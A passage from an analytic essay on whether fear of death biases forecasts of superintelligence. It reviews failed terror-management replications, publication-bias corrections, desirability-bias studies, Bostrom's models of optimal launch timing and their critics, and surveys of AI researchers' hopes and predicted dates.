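Two other teams also got null results. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad tested 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and 784 Americans online, and did not find the usual increase in patriotism. In *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*, Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023) found no effect on 895 Japanese adults' unconscious bias against Koreans. Some psychologists think that East Asians fear death less or are more accepting of it. If they are right, the absence of uploading from popular Japanese books on robots is less of a problem for Proudfoot, because the fear of death would be weaker in Japan.

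One part of the theory has found support, though not in the expected form. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether writing about death makes thoughts of death come to mind more easily. In 22 laboratories, 3,447 students wrote about either death or dental pain and then did a word task. In one version, they completed fragments such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Out of six possible death-related words, students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more than those who had written about dental pain.

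The reminder had a small effect, which was largest when the word task came immediately. After a delay, people produced fewer death-related words, whereas the theory predicts that such thoughts come back more strongly. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on this experiment, describes the theory's account of the delay as an assumption that researchers added afterwards to explain their results. Rife and colleagues point out that writing about any topic might bring related words to mind, so the effect may not be specific to death. They also collected their data starting in spring 2020, in the first year of the pandemic, when people who wrote about dental pain may have had death on their minds too.

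### Small studies and missing failures

The failures are easier to understand given how small most earlier studies were. Rife and colleagues note that the first test of the theory, in 1989, had only 32 participants. A typical experiment in the literature has had about 28 people per group.

In an experiment of that size, the groups have to differ by about 0.54 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.37, an experiment will find a significant difference only about 27 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, it will exaggerate the effect by at least 45 per cent. If journals then publish mainly the significant results, the published average will be much too high, even if every researcher reports their data honestly.

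*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, by Schindler and colleagues, combined 64 results on whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but it was smaller under methods that correct for missing or massaged results, which suggests that the average was inflated.

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, applied several such corrections to between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method, and got conflicting results. They conclude that some studies detected real effects, but that most studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. They advise researchers to plan for a correlation of 0.18, about half the old average, and to follow expert guidance closely. They note that in the Many Labs project, estimates were somewhat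 higher in laboratories that took the original authors' advice.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks this is too kind. In Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), he cites the paper's own estimate that if researchers repeated every study, including the unpublished ones, about 8 per cent would give a significant result. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 17 per cent, and chance alone would give 5. The published results therefore can't rule out that none of the studies found a real effect, though he adds that they can't show this either.

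Schimmack later argued in Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* that Chen and colleagues had mistaken one kind of test statistic for another when coding the data, which inflated their effect sizes. With consistent data, his estimates of the average effect fall to between 0.12 and 0.17 standard deviations.

| Source of the estimate | Difference between groups, in standard deviations |
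|---|---|
| Average of 277 published experiments | 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues, for planning new studies | 0.37 |
| Replication Index, after correcting the data | 0.12–0.17 |
| Klein and colleagues, 21 laboratories | 0.07 |

The dispute also turned personal. In July 2025, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared the social psychology of death dead and accused Steven Heine, one of Chen's co-authors, of motivated reasoning, a charge that also appears in the argument about Kurzweil. A week later, in *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Inzlicht (2025) admitted he had got a little carried away and introduced Heine's reply.

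Chen and colleagues are probably right that a literature this large contains some real effects, but nobody can say which ones, or whether those reported in the experiments on life extension are among them. If Vail and colleagues divided their 360 atheists evenly, each of the four conditions had 90 people. To show that the life-extension material removed the effect of a death reminder, they had to compare two differences, which takes more people than detecting one. If the reminder really raised defensiveness by 0.37 standard deviations after the afterlife material and not at all after the life-extension material, they had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting this. Their finding may still be right, but it needs a much larger replication before it can count as strong evidence.

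### Whether people expect what they want

Critics of the forecasters claim that people who want a technology come to think it is more likely or closer than it is. A link between fear of death and approval of a technology is not enough to support this claim. Psychologists call the effect the critics describe the desirability bias and have usually studied it with games and sport.

In the standard experiment, a person learns how many cards in a pack are marked and predicts whether the next card will be marked. Some people win money if it is, and others lose money. People predict a marked card much more often when it would win them money. But when experimenters ask for the chance of a marked card instead of a yes-or-no prediction, this bias is usually much weaker or absent. The psychologist Paul Windschitl and colleagues argued in 2010 that people know the odds well enough, but guess the outcome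 they hope for when they can only guess.

If this also applies to technology, the wish to survive should affect forecasts most where the evidence is weakest, as it is for Kurzweil's medical robots. A forecaster who finds 2035 and 2065 about equally defensible may well choose the one they prefer.

Experience doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Cade Massey and colleagues asked fans of American football teams for predictions every week of the 2008 season and paid them for accuracy. The fans were too optimistic about their favourite teams, and just as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks. Kurzweil has similarly kept postponing his date for escape velocity, although only a couple of his dates have passed, whereas the fans saw a result every week.

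Fans and card players differ greatly from people who forecast the singularity. So do the students, atheists and library visitors in the studies of life extension and uploading, most of whom had no public forecast to defend. Writing about death for a few minutes is also very different from having a lifelong wish to avoid it. Kurzweil has been thinking about his father's death for decades, so if a short reminder had no effect on him, that would be weak evidence that the wish had no effect.

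An experiment could test this more directly by reminding half the participants of death and then asking everyone for the year in which they expect mind uploading. If the true effect were 0.15 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A cheaper approach would be to add a few questions about fear of death to an existing survey of AI researchers. With 1,580 respondents, as in the AI Impacts survey of 2024, the survey would have the same chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.07 between fear and predicted dates. Such a correlation wouldn't prove that fear had moved the dates, since people who expect to be uploaded soon might fear death less as a result. But finding no correlation in a sample that size would make it hard to argue that fear of death has much to do with what AI researchers in general expect.

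## Wanting superintelligence soon and expecting it soon

Critics who explain Kurzweil's dates by his wish not to die claim that wanting superintelligence soon distorted his estimate of when it will come. But a person can have good reason to want it soon and still estimate its date as objectively as anyone else, just as a patient can want a new heart this week and expect to wait a year for a donor. Nick Bostrom has worked out when it would be reasonable to want superintelligence soon. Whether wanting it affects people's forecasts is a separate question, which people who expect superintelligence soon but dread it help to answer.

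### Bostrom's surgery comparison

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people now alive should want somebody to launch a superintelligence, given that it might greatly extend their lives or kill them all. He leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation. Leaving out future generations is a big change from his earlier work, which treated human extinction as uniquely bad largely because of the enormous number of people who might otherwise live.

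Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because a patient who refuses the operation isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a breakthrough nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 years if the launch goes well and none if it goes badly. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

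(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The arithmetic behind the inputs is rough but reasonable. Bostrom gets 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. Forty years is slightly too low, because people who reach 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 50 would only reduce the threshold to 96 per cent. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. Someone with a constant annual risk of 0.07 per cent would live another 1,400 years on average.

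It is much less certain that superintelligence would give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. But if success gave people even a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years, and 60 years otherwise, the average would rise to 194 years and the threshold to 79 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people value their thousandth extra year as much as their tenth.

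### Waiting, discounting and diminishing value

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a launch today has a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting has a cost, because an average of 40 remaining years corresponds to 2.5 per cent of people dying each year. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more lives than the wait would cost. In symbols, that happens when the risk has fallen to

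(m − n) / (m + r)

where m is the death rate before the launch (1/40), n is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a tenth each year). This gives a risk of 19 per cent, which the research reaches after 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

Faster and slower safety progress can both shorten the wait. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, 1.7 years are enough. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, people should launch immediately at the original 50 per cent, because too many of them would die before the research made much difference. (The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong has an apparent slip in one case. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives about 31.)

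Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years that are further away, so he discounts them by 3 per cent a year. Life after a successful launch may be twice as good as it is now. Extra life may also be worth less to people who already have a lot of it, so he uses estimates from health economics under which doubling the total makes it worth about 1.7 times as much. The table adds these complications one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's and assume a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The second column applies the same settings to the choice between launching now and never launching.

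| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait from 20% risk | From 50% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years discounted | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Life also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra life also worth less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

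The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on its assumptions. Discounting at 3 per cent a year cuts it by more than half on its own, because 1,400 expected years are then worth only about 33 years, and the original 40 are worth 18. The waits change less, but even with all three complications and the best wait, people in these examples would launch at an 18 to 22 per cent risk of human extinction.

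In a more elaborate model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the following year, and more slowly after that. Suppose AGI is five years away, today's risk is 50 per cent, and research before AGI lowers it by 5 per cent a year. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years once AGI is available. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

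This is an argument for wanting AGI early, but it depends on rates that Bostrom chose for illustration. Someone who thinks researchers will learn more from weaker systems, which are easier to control, would have much less reason to hurry.

The models also show why age should affect what people want. In the first waiting model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 13 years for a person with 60 years left to live and four months for a person with ten. Bostrom therefore thinks the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, though he adds that an old person with a beloved grandchild may not. An 80-year-old can rationally want superintelligence sooner than a 20-year-old does. But age gives them no reason to disagree about when it will come, and in the data that AI Impacts analysed, older forecasters' dates were hardly earlier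 than younger forecasters'.

### Future generations and other omissions

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. That seems plausible, given that the German adults who said how long they would like to live gave an average of about 88 years. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Heart patients choose to have surgery, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk whether or not they had agreed to it. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

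Bostrom ends his paper by denying that its analysis supports any particular policy. Häggström calls an earlier passage limiting the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers draw. This criticism is partly fair, because although Bostrom states the restriction clearly, even in his subtitle, he also writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison.

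Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made similar criticisms in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He pointed out that people now alive also want happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, but replied that people also want their parents to live, which favors an earlier date, and that AI could help people understand the world. He thinks a moral view that counts only existing people is worth studying separately because it may be one part of a more plausible view, but he does not consider it correct on its own.

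The reply about parents and children works reasonably well for people who are already alive. It doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom left for a later analysis. Another participant objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. In the simplest model, a generation with 30 years left should accept any gamble with more than about a 2 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life. If people in the Middle Ages had taken a gamble with a 3 per cent chance of success, very probably nobody would be alive today.

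Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but the best date changes a lot even if people give future generations only a little weight. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk and a best wait of 9.4 years, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make human survival more likely could wait almost 20 years, which would cut the risk of extinction from 19 to about 6 per cent.

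The model also leaves out how the deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56, though hardly anyone would call it acceptable. Bostrom has replied that he meant the simple model to show only the effect on life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable.

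He says little about life extension without superintelligence. He acknowledges that anti-ageing treatments could postpone the best launch date considerably. For example, if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and he keeps the death rate before launch constant in his main models. The omission could matter a great deal. If ordinary medicine gave people an average of 200 more years, the best wait in the same example would rise from 9.4 years to 24, and the risk at launch would fall to 4 per cent.

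Bostrom replies that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but has been slow so far. He thinks cryonics may already preserve people well enough, but few people want it. The human trials are still at an early stage, which supports his caution. Still, the calculation should include the small chance of a breakthrough, just as it should include the small chance of 1,400 years.

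Someone who cares mainly about the survival of people now alive can therefore reasonably want superintelligence fairly soon, though the case is much weaker for anyone who also cares whether humanity continues. Neither position implies anything about when superintelligence will arrive, and a person could accept every step of Bostrom's argument and still expect it in 2150.

### Whether hopeful people give earlier dates

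If the wish to live makes people expect superintelligence early, those who hope for it should give earlier dates than those who fear it. AI Impacts suggested testing a version of this by checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

Existing surveys are harder to use because "optimist" can mean someone who expects AI soon or someone who expects it to turn out well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which could mean either. Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the word both ways in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The researchers they surveyed in 2019 were hopeful about what human-level AI would do for society, but as a group gave it only even odds of arriving by 2060. Hope evidently doesn't guarantee an early forecast,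 although a group average can't show whether the most hopeful researchers gave the earliest dates.

A smaller survey comes closer to separating the preference from the belief. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", and how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. AI safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", yet they disagreed most strongly with that claim, averaging 1.86 compared with 3.18 for academics and 2.93 for people in industry. The safety researchers were also the most inclined to think existing methods could produce AGI.

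This is the opposite of what we would expect if hope explained the forecasts, but it is weak evidence. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and people who think AGI is close are more likely to take up safety work. The statement also combines how far away AGI is with whether it is worrying, and someone could expect AGI in ten years and still see nothing to worry about. Field did not ask these experts when they expected AGI.

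AI Impacts' much larger surveys cover both dates and outcomes, and they show that many researchers have both hopes and fears about superhuman AI. The blogger Zvi quotes the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey*. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as human extinction. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely good one.

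Changes in the forecasts over time are more informative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers' dates moved 13 to 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on the question. If a surge of hope had caused this, fear should have fallen, but it stayed roughly the same. In 2022, AI Impacts reported that 48 per cent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. In 2023 the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question. This pattern fits a reaction to improved language models much better than a change of mood.

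A correlation between people's hopes and their predicted dates would be better evidence than any of these averages, but it could also mislead. If superintelligence comes soon, researchers will have less time to make it safe, so people who expect it early have a good reason to expect it to go badly. People who predict early dates would therefore tend to be more fearful, even if hope also led some people to predict earlier dates, and the two effects could cancel out in the correlation.

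### People who expect it soon and dread it

Some of the earliest dates come from people who hope they are wrong. One is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose forecast for 2027 frightens him. Häggström, who wrote his essay at 58, worried that AI would kill him before he turned 65.

A date before Häggström's 65th birthday falls within his expected lifetime, as Kurzweil's 2032 falls within his. On a chart like Maes and Kelly's, both dates would count as support for the Maes–Garreau law, although Kurzweil hopes the technology will save his life and Häggström fears it will end his. People who fear the technology also predict early dates, so something other than the hope of rescue can produce the pattern. The simplest candidate explanation is that both men have seen machines improve quickly and expect this to continue.

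This weakens the case for hope as a general explanation of early dates, but hope may still have influenced Kurzweil's own. Hope could also have started a belief that people now hold without it. Yudkowsky once hoped for the singularity and now fears it, but someone who changes their mind about whether superintelligence will be good may not reconsider when it will come. Legg took his first ideas about dates from a book by Kurzweil, and a reader can adopt a hopeful author's dates without sharing the hope.

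Forecasters who fear superintelligence also have motives for predicting it soon. An early date is useful to a campaigner who wants governments to act this year. Caution can also lead to early forecasts. If preparing five years too early wastes some money and preparing five years too late is fatal, a sensible person prepares for the early date, and may gradually come to treat it as the most likely one.

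Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to hurry AGI. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei of Anthropic more than money does. Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of powerful AI, and thinks it may be only a few years away. Ambition could affect his forecast whether or not he fears death, because an early date makes the person building the technology more important.

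Experiments on desirability bias suggest that a motive such as the wish to avoid death would influence forecasts most where the evidence is inconclusive. To isolate the effect of that wish, researchers would have to compare people who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and would gain equal money and status from its arrival, but differ in how much they want to live for centuries.
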